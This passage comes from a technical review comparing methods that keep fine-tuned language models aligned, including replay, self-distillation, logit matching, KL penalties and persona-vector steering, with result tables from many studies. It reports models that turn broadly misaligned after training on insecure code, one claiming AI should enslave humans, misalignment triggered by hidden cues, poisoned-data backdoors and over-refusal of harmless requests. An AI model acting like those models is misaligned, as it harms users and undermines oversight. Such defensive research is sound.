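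The rewritten answers explain most of this. Fang and colleagues tested each stage of the process on two models:

| Training data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| With unfiltered synthetic data | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| With filtered prompts | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| With unsafe answers removed | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| With unsafe answers rewritten as refusals | 0.50% | 0.58% |

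The model's own answers, without rewriting, fully preserved OLMo 2's refusals but barely helped preserve Llama 3's. Removing unsafe answers prevented about half of Llama 3's loss of refusals. Only the rewritten refusals produced the dramatic result. The theory doesn't cover them because it assumes that the synthetic answers are the aligned model's unchanged answers.

That leaves the OLMo 2 comparison as the only direct evidence that synthetic data can replace the original. The result is encouraging because GR-SAP did at least as well as the real data, even though the real data had the advantage that two of its three parts came from the same collections as two of the four test sets. But fine-tuning had raised OLMo 2's rate by only 0.35 percentage points, so there was little damage for replay to prevent. The comparison also used a version of OLMo 2 that had been through SFT but not the later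 preference training and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether replay can preserve what those stages add.

The measurements are also somewhat circular, because WildGuard both chose which answers to rewrite and graded the final models. The choice of grader can matter a lot. Before fine-tuning, WildGuard rated 37.3% of Mistral's answers unsafe, while another classifier, Llama-Guard-3, rated only 23.6% that way.

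Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which is a more serious gap. One of their examples of an unsafe answer is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for someone writing a crime novel. Many users would consider that a legitimate request, and a model trained to refuse it would lose some of its prior behaviour.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) show how large this kind of loss can be in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral and Llama 3 with LoRA in successive stages on code, German summaries and science questions. Each stage included 5,000 task examples and the same 500 safety examples from a public dataset. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer.

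They varied only how the model learned from the safety examples. One version used ordinary SFT on the supplied answers. Another trained the model to match the aligned checkpoint's logits on the same text, without imitating the answers themselves. A third did both. The table gives averages over three task orders:

| Training on the safety examples | Mistral: harmful responses | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama 3: harmful responses | Llama 3: over-refusal |
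|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Imitate supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Match the old model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Imitating the supplied answers almost eliminated Mistral's harmful responses, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in a difficult test set. Matching the old model kept the rates of harmful responses and unnecessary refusals near their starting points, so Mistral still gave many harmful responses and Llama 3 remained extremely cautious. All the methods scored similarly on the new tasks, so a firm that tested only its own task would not notice these differences.

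The balance of examples also matters. In two further runs on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined both kinds of training and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while harmful responses rose by 1 to 6. A firm that uses rewritten refusals should therefore include plenty of harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with the aligned model's helpful answers.

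### What replay leaves out

GR-SAP's 38 topics all concern safety, so training on its replay set doesn't directly rehearse anything else. Fang and colleagues suggest extending the method to other kinds of alignment, but each would need its own prompts, and some behaviour is hard to elicit with a single question, such as how a model responds when a user repeats a false claim for ten turns. Xu and colleagues did generate longer conversations, though their smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

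Sampling without a topic list avoids this problem in principle, but it rarely produces unusual situations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in a medical emergency, a replay set of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. A firm could sample far more conversations and keep the unusual ones, but it would then have to decide what counts as unusual.

Replay can also preserve the old model's flaws. If the aligned checkpoint invents legal citations or gives in to flattery, its answers will include these faults, and SFT will train the model on them along with everything else. Filtering removes only the faults that someone looks for. Even faultless samples are an imperfect record, and training a model on its own text can still degrade it somewhat.

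Fang and colleagues used only harmless task data, so they didn't test how well replay works when a firm's data is contaminated. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen a hidden backdoor from poisoned data, especially when the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones in task and format. In most of their experiments, the model itself wrote the clean examples before it was fine-tuned.

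## Can the old checkpoint restore what fine-tuning has erased?

A firm that discovers the damage only after fine-tuning doesn't have to start again. If it kept the aligned checkpoint, it can run a second, shorter round of training that moves the fine-tuned model back toward the old one on prompts where the old behaviour matters. Replay trains on answers that the old model wrote in advance. On-policy distillation uses the new model's own answers instead:

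1. Give the fine-tuned model a prompt and let it write an answer.
2. Run the old model over that answer and record the probability it gives to each token.
3. Score each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. Make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. Repeat with fresh answers from the updated model.

The score of a token is

ln p_old(token) − ln p_θ(token)

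where both models see the same prompt and the same answer so far. Take the earlier example of a harmful request that the old model refused 95% of the time and the fine-tuned one refuses 60% of the time. A refusal scores ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46, and compliance scores ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08. Weighted by how often the new model gives each answer, the average is −0.56. That is the KL divergence from new to old with its sign reversed, so raising the average score brings the models together.

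Stored answers contain only text that the old model would write, so they don't show how to continue after a fine-tuned model makes an early mistake. On-policy distillation trains on the fine-tuned model's own answers, including those mistakes. It also tends to correct the words where a mistake begins. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, gives the example of a small model that treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. A larger model's scores penalised the phrases that led the small model astray, but not its wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. In a response to a harmful request, most of the correction would probably fall on the first few words.

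### An assistant that learned company documents

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. It started from Qwen3-8B, a chat model whose original training data it didn't have. As proxy data, it took the prompts of Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, and had Qwen3-8B answer them. It then trained the model on different mixtures of documents and chat, and tested it on questions about the company and on IFEval:

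| Model | Company knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replay prevented most of the forgetting, but no mixture preserved the model's original IFEval score. Chat answers from the larger Qwen3-32B worked less well than the model's own. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

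To repair the mixed model, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B to score the mixed model's answers to Tulu 3 prompts. This recovered four of the six points the model had lost on IFEval. Its knowledge score also rose by five points, although this phase used no company documents. Better chat skills may have helped the model use what it had learned in earlier training.

The result is encouraging, but the company repaired the mildly damaged model, which had lost six points, rather than the one that had lost 40.

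### Why a model drifts when it trains on its own answers

Even a training mixture made up entirely of chat lowered the IFEval score. To study this drop more directly, Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and used them for SFT on the same model. The IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though training on data from the model's own distribution should change nothing on average.

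The company's explanation is that any finite batch differs a little from the distribution it came from. Suppose a model opens half its answers one way and half another. A batch of four answers splits evenly only 37.5% of the time, and otherwise SFT pushes the model toward whichever opening was more common in the batch. After that update, the stored answers no longer come from the current model, so later updates can move it further from its original behavior.

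On-policy distillation avoids this because its target is the old model's probabilities. When the two models assign the same probabilities, every token scores zero, even if the batch is unbalanced. If the new model drifts, the scores push it back toward the old one. Replay can still be worth using, as the company's mixtures show, but a firm shouldn't expect it to prevent drift entirely.

### An independent test of the repair

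Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried the same repair on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after ordinary SFT on three tasks. They also tested a method of their own, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which tries to avoid the damage in the first place. Before training, the model scored 32.1% on the science task, 42.9% on tool use and 30.1% on medicine. The average in the table covers six older benchmarks, including IFEval and TruthfulQA:

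| Training | New task | Average of old skills | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.5% | 74.3% | 47.9% |
| Science, SFT | 66.2% | 53.4% | 35.3% | 36.8% |
| Science, SFT then repair | 66.0% | 60.2% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Science, SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 66.8% | 46.5% |
| Tool use, SFT | 63.2% | 56.0% | 49.8% | 37.5% |
| Tool use, SFT then repair | 63.1% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 49.1% |
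| Tool use, SDFT | 70.6% | 65.4% | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Medicine, SFT | 35.5% | 60.2% | 56.6% | 39.8% |
| Medicine, SFT then repair | 35.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% | 42.3% |
| Medicine, SDFT | 40.2% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 47.3% |

The repair hardly affected the new skills, but it recovered only 45% to 81% of the average loss, a smaller share than in the Thinking Machines experiment. On IFEval, it recovered fewer than 18 of the 39 points the science model had lost. Longer training or better prompts might have recovered more, but a firm with a badly damaged model can't count on a full recovery.

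### Teaching with a worked answer

SDFT uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the firm's question, the lawyer's answer, and an instruction to write its own response. The student receives only the question and generates an answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. The lawyer's answer influences what the student learns, but the student isn't trained to copy it. The method needs no reward or proxy data, so it is strictly data-free.

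It depends on the teacher being good at the new task while staying close to the old model. On the tool-use data, the original model solved 42% of the problems without a worked answer and all of them with one. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. (The 0.68 describes the original model when shown an answer, not the finished student.)

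SDFT preserved the old skills almost fully on average and learned more than SFT. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model on the three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost each one with SFT as training on the next task began. SDFT can also teach new facts. After SDFT on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of test questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT.

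The method takes about four times as long as SFT because the student has to generate answers during training. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the science task, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher whose prompt includes a text. A contaminated dataset, which the experiments didn't test, could cause a more serious problem of the same kind, because the teacher's prompt would then include a harmful answer as its example.

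### Learning from raw documents

Our firm's manuals are not questions and answers. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, adapt the idea to ordinary text with a method called Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC):

1. Pick several sentences from a document.
2. Have a frozen copy of the original model predict each sentence with all the preceding text in view.
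3. Have the student predict the same sentence without that text.
4. Train the student to match the frozen model's probabilities.

The student can match the teacher's predictions only by learning what the earlier text contained. Because the student generates no answers during training, DiSC is faster than SDFT but isn't on-policy.

The team trained four chat models on 5,000 invented news stories and tested them with questions about the news. These are the results for two of the models:

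| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: news | IFEval | Maths | Llama-3.1-8B: news | IFEval | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 20.1% | 85.3% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary, tuned for the news | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 35.1% | 68.1% | 14.7% |
| Ordinary, tuned to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 33.9% | 82.0% | 20.5% |
| DiSC, tuned to limit forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 44.9% | 79.1% | 19.9% |

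To limit forgetting, the team chose learning rates that lowered scores on IFEval, maths or coding by no more than about five points. A better learning rate alone preserved most of the old skills, so DiSC's main advantage is that it learned much more of the news for a similar amount of forgetting. Since the team chose the rates using the same benchmarks it reports, a firm might see somewhat more forgetting on behaviour it hadn't tested.

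Padmanabhan and colleagues also found good evidence that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained state. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. That could simply mean that the largest gains leave the most to lose. But post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on invented news raised it to 53.9%, which general damage wouldn't do.

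### When self-distillation forgets more

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about self-distillation in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, and compared SDPO with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives each answer a single score. SDPO is a close relative of SDFT in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt.

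SDPO learned faster at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the score on competition maths from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. After all four stages, SDPO's maths score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from the original model's 48.9%. With a teacher that changed quickly during training, the model collapsed to near-zero scores after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

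Their explanation is that a teacher that is shown one solution favours it over others that are just as good. This moves the student further from the old model than accuracy requires, much as labelling every even digit 0 did in the *RL's Razor* example. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that such a teacher cannot be closer to the old model than the nearest model with the same success rate. SDFT shares this weakness, although its teacher was much closer to the old model than the SFT model was.

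Some of SDPO's forgetting may come from its settings, because it used a learning rate ten times GRPO's and four times as many questions per step. Still, the result shows that a model can forget even when it trains on its own answers. Averaging the maths model's weights with the original ones, as in merging, undid part of the harm. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%.

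### Fixed and moving teachers

A teacher can keep its original weights or follow the student. The usual way to make it follow is a running average:

θ_teacher ← (1 − α)·θ_teacher + α·θ_student

After 50 steps, the original weights still make up 61% of the teacher at α = 1%, but only 8% at α = 5%.

A moving teacher can help when the aim is to learn a new skill, because a frozen one falls behind as the student improves. SDFT learned less with a frozen teacher than with a running average, and became unstable when the current student served as its own teacher. In SDPO's maths training, an update rate of 1% gave the best overall results and 5% the worst. Replacing the teacher with the current student every ten steps did slightly better than never updating it (averaging 72.9% against 71.9% on five benchmarks), but for tool use the frozen teacher was best.

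Restoring old behaviour requires a fixed teacher, just as a KL penalty requires the original aligned checkpoint as its reference. A firm that uses SDFT with a teacher that changes during training therefore needs a separate way to preserve refusals. It could keep the aligned checkpoint as a second, frozen teacher and use it only on prompts that elicit the old behaviour.

### Bringing back refusals

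The main distillation experiments measured instruction following, knowledge, maths and code. TruthfulQA is the closest to a test of values, but it covers only common misconceptions. None of these experiments tested refusals.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma et al., 2026) tests distillation from two frozen teachers: the aligned checkpoint for harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model for examples of the new task. The student starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learns to match the appropriate teacher's probabilities. Despite the paper's title, the student learns from stored texts rather than its own answers, so the results support distillation in general more than on-policy distillation.

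The team first trained three chat models to write database queries, with 1,500 harmful examples in the mix:

| Model | Harmful responses: original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Query score before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

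All three models returned close to their original rates and kept the new skill. For Llama, this took 1,250 task examples, 250 harmful examples and about 15 minutes. The test prompts came from the same collection as the harmful training data, which probably improved the results. The team didn't measure over-refusal.

In a different prompt format, the repaired Llama model answered 19.7% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 18.6% in that format. Guo, Ma and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the repair, but the repair mostly restored a weakness the original model already had. The format used for the repair matters more. When the team repaired the model in one format and tested it in the fine-tuning format, it still answered 35.6% of harmful requests. A firm should therefore run the repair in the format its customers will use.

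The method also relies on knowing which examples are harmful. If our firm hasn't noticed the bad examples in its support logs, it will label them as ordinary task data, and the fine-tuned teacher will help preserve what the model learned from them.

Self-distillation can also add refusals that a model never had. *PolicyAlign* (2026) does this by showing the teacher a written safety policy. It reports no harmful responses from any of its three models on one standard test, and less over-refusal than other alignment methods. This is useful to a developer who wants a stricter model, but it doesn't test whether distillation can recover the old model.

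### Erased or only displaced?

If fine-tuning only displaces refusals, a small correction should be enough to bring them back. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. They measured each model's loss on 330 harmful texts before and after fine-tuning, and found correlations between the two sets of losses of 0.85 to 0.99. For other kinds of text, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

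A high correlation is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that the model still ranks harmful texts in much the same order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.995 after LoRA training, but the harmful-response rate had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%.

Their repair method is more convincing than the argument behind it. It changes the LoRA adapter by

Δθ = H⁻¹ · ∇L_harmful

where ∇L_harmful is the direction that most quickly makes harmful text less likely, and H describes how sharply the loss on useful text curves. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the change in directions where it would hurt useful text most. The method needs examples of both kinds of text, so it uses proxy data.

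The repair lowered the harmful-response rate from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5. It also reduced some other losses. Fine-tuning had lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 56.3% to 44.5%, and the repair raised it to 53.3%. But on a harder test that gets past a model's opening refusal, Llama's harmful-response rate was 47.4% originally, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. By that measure, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues reversed only about half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

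Two other methods copy parts of the old model directly and need no further training. *NLSR* identifies neurons that matter for safety and replaces the ones that fine-tuning changed most with neurons from a reference model built from the aligned checkpoint. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) transfers the old model's refusal direction into the new model's weights.

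The most striking result needs only one example. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama 2 write the refusals. They chose a single pair, looking for one that would bring the model close to the original on harmful prompts while leaving its outputs on the new task alone. Then they trained the damaged model on that pair for ten passes. These are harmful-response rates for models that had learned to summarise dialogues, with and without 100 harmful examples in the data:

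| Model | Original | Harmless data | After one refusal | Contaminated data | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 98.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 99.1% | 10.6% |

Scores on the new task changed by at most 0.3 points. For a Llama 2 model trained on harmful data, each of three general refusal examples brought the rate to 0.3% or less, but one about malware left it at 16.4%.

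Zhang, He and colleagues explain this by showing that training on different refusals moves the weights in similar directions. In the four models they measured, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the squared length of a refusal's gradient, so one good example can replace many.

This doesn't establish that the old refusals came back. All three models fell below their original rates, so they refused requests they used to answer. The main tests cover harmful requests, the new task, general knowledge and chat quality, but not over-refusal. As with Guo, Chen and colleagues' ten-example repair, the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks suspicious, using an ability to recognize harm that comes mostly from pretraining.

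Fast recovery also doesn't prove that the behaviour was still there. Thinking Machines trained a base model on maths with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used on-policy distillation to train a fresh copy of the base model to match it. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, although it had never had the reinforcement learning. A better test of displacement would be to train a base model with no alignment training on the same single refusal. If that model began refusing just as quickly, the one-example repair would be no evidence that the old refusals had survived.

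## Which methods hold up when tested side by side?

Nearly every method so far was tested by the team that proposed it, using a model, data and test prompts the team chose, but two teams have compared several methods using the same training runs. Alssum and colleagues measured refusals, and Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues measured emergent misalignment (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

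### Refusals after harmless training

Alssum and colleagues aligned a Llama 2 7B base model using 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained the model with rank-8 LoRA on one of three tasks: maths problems, the sentiment of film reviews, or Python programming. They used a Llama-Guard model to judge its answers to three public sets of harmful requests.

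The team's preferred method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), saves the aligned model's logits, z, for its buffer of stored harmful requests. Fine-tuning then minimises

L_task + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

where x is a request from the buffer and f_θ(x) is the new model's logits for it.

A-GEM uses the same kind of buffer to correct the direction of each update. It computes one gradient, g, for the new task and another, g_safe, for the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the new task would make the stored refusals less likely. A-GEM then replaces g with

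g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

If g = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The correction keeps the first component and removes the second, which would have undone refusals. Refresh Learning also replays stored examples, but it takes a small, noisy unlearning step before each ordinary update to keep the model from memorising old material too closely.

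The table orders the methods by what they need besides the aligned checkpoint and the new data. "Harm" is the harmful-response rate, and the other columns give performance on the new task:

| Method | Also needs | Maths: harm | Maths: score | Sentiment: harm | Sentiment: accuracy | Code: harm | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
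| Learning without Forgetting | Nothing | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | Base model | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | Fisher values for the old behaviour | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| A-GEM | Original safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | Original safety examples | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
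| DER | Original safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The three methods that used original safety examples were clearly the safest. Without those examples, our firm's best option is Learning without Forgetting, which came close to them on refusals but learned less maths. The shortfall in maths can be larger in other models. After training on maths, Mistral 7B scored 49.8% with plain fine-tuning, 48.2% with DER and 36.6% with Learning without Forgetting.

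EWC did poorly on both maths and code. On maths, the model learned but EWC hardly protected refusals, though a stronger penalty might have fixed this. On code, EWC protected refusals fairly well but prevented most of the learning, and a weaker penalty would presumably have reduced that protection. These results are disappointing because EWC had Fisher values for refusals, the behaviour it was meant to protect.

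A firm could still imitate DER with proxy data, much as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did when they matched the old model on public safety examples. The buffer needn't be large. In a maths fine-tuning run with contaminated data, Alssum and colleagues found that cutting DER's buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised the harmful-response rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Refusals after contaminated training

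The team next replaced a tenth of the training data with harmful requests and harmful answers. They kept the three most balanced methods and added three from the safety literature: Lisa, Safe LoRA, and SafeInstr, which simply mixes safety examples into the training data. Over-refusal is the average rate on three sets of harmless requests, for the maths model:

| Method | Maths: harm | Sentiment: harm | Code: harm | Maths score | Over-refusal |
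|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% | 23.0% | – |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 21.4% | – |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 20.6% | – |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 20.8% | 14.4% |

A-GEM got much worse, probably because harmful examples directly conflict with the stored refusals. Safe LoRA preserved the new skill well but did almost nothing for refusals on the sentiment task. Hsu and colleagues had much better results with Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The homemade alignment or the choice of threshold could explain the difference. It could also be that alignment has no separate directions to project onto, as Ponkshe and colleagues argue. SafeInstr, which is ordinary replay, came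 within about six points of DER on every task.

Learning without Forgetting appears to perform best here, with few harmful responses, little over-refusal and no need for old data, but someone may have entered one set of its harmful-response rates twice. All three rates exactly match those in the table for harmless data, while the rates for every other method in both tables changed. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The coding scores differ between the two tables, so the whole row isn't a copy, and a third table gives a harmful-response rate of 2.8% for harmless maths data.

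The error would matter because the protection from Learning without Forgetting depends heavily on the amount of contamination. When harmful examples made up 20% of the maths data, the harmful-response rate with this method was 55.6%, and at 30% it was 59.9%. The corresponding rates were 3.5% and 4.8% with DER, and 3.9% and 7.1% with Lisa. If the 10% figure is wrong, Learning without Forgetting may fail at a lower level of contamination than it appears to. A firm that suspects its support logs contain harmful examples shouldn't rely on the method until someone repeats the experiment.

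The over-refusal figures are also hard to interpret because Alssum and colleagues don't list the aligned model's rate before fine-tuning alongside them. If that model already refused 15% of these harmless requests, DER preserved its behaviour and Learning without Forgetting made it more permissive, but if it refused 3%, DER made it overcautious.

### Bad examples that spread

Contaminated data can cause other problems besides the loss of refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original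 model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

This is emergent misalignment, and insecure code isn't the only cause. Other teams have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Such advice is easier to imagine in a firm's files than deliberately insecure code, but the experiments used whole datasets of bad answers rather than a few stray ones.

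Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code still usually refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. They also produced emergent misalignment in a base model with no alignment training. Forgetting alignment training therefore can't be the whole cause, and a method that only protects old refusals may not help.

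### Five kinds of defence

Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5 on bad answers about code, law, medicine or security. All 5,400 training examples in each dataset were bad, so this is a far harsher test than accidental contamination. The researchers then asked the trained models 24 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

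The KL penalty, LDIFS (the feature-matching method of Mukhoti and colleagues) and inoculation prompting are all defences that need no outside data. Inoculation prompting trains the model with a system prompt that describes it as an evil, malicious assistant, then restores the ordinary prompt when the model is in use. The hope is that the model will learn to give bad answers only when told to be evil.

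Persona-vector steering does something similar inside the network. The team has the original model answer a set of questions under an evil system prompt and again under a helpful one, then takes the difference between the average hidden states at one layer. Call this difference e. During training, they replace the hidden state h with

h + α · e

The added vector already pushes the model toward bad answers during training, so fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The vector is removed after training. This method requires some questions and a judge to check that the answers show the trait, but it doesn't require a stored training set.

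The last defence, interleaving, adds harmless instruction examples from a public dataset. In its most elaborate form, it scores each candidate example by

s = (L_bad − L_old) / (L_old + ε)

where L_old is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, L_bad is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. If L_old is 1.0 and L_bad is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model is unlikely to give. The team removed refusals from the selection because they made answers to general questions less coherent.

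Besides public data, selection requires misaligned models trained on bad answers from other fields, and few firms would want to train them. A simpler version uses only the public prompts and has the aligned checkpoint answer them.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. All columns except the first are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the team's results, and the interleaving rows all add 5% extra data:

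| Method | Broad misalignment, legal data | Broad misalignment, average | Incoherent answers | Bad answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.3% | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
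| Persona vector | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.3% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, model's own answers | 2.5% | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.8% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues judge selected examples to be the best method overall. They write for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Such companies want customers to be able to teach a model almost anything without side effects, so learning the bad answers in the last column counts as a success.

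Our firm has the opposite interest, because if its files contain bad legal advice by accident, it wants a model that behaves well on law too. For that purpose, the KL penalty has the best results in the table. It nearly eliminated broad misalignment, kept answers coherent and roughly halved the bad advice, without outside data.

However, the results depend on the penalty's strength, λ. On the legal data, broad misalignment was 23.5% at λ = 0.01, 18.4% at 0.03, 3.0% at 0.1 and close to zero at 0.3. The table reports 2.2% for the same setting that gave 3.0% here, and most of these results are single runs, so small differences between methods mean little. When the team regraded some of the answers with the larger GPT-4o, the scores shifted but the ranking of methods stayed much the same.

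Selected examples lost their lead in the 32-billion-parameter model. Broad misalignment averaged 30.3% with plain fine-tuning, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 0.6% with the persona vector. With 5% extra data, selected examples gave a rate of 4.5%, hardly better than the 5.2% from random ones. Selection brought the rate down to 0.3% only with 50% extra data. Inoculation prompting also gave a rate of 4.5%, much better than in the smaller model.

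### Misalignment that waits for a cue

A low misalignment rate on general questions may also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

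Another experiment trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. The model answered general questions normally but sometimes gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Repairs made after fine-tuning may also leave misalignment that general questions miss, since further training on up to 10,000 helpful chat examples didn't remove the effect of insecure code.

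Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. After training, system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues saw less of this misalignment, but still some, when the model trained on its own answers.

A firm that relies on interleaving should therefore write some of its test questions in the style of its own data. For a model trained on contracts, a test question could ask for everyday advice in the form of a numbered clause.

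A model's self-reports may be better material for interleaving than benign examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing them in worked better than either benign examples or inoculation prompting for a GPT-4.1 model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Developers can also try to inoculate a model during midtraining, before release. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), this lowered misalignment outside the training domain from 41% to 17%, about as well as inoculation prompting, but a customer can't add midtraining to a finished model.

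### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

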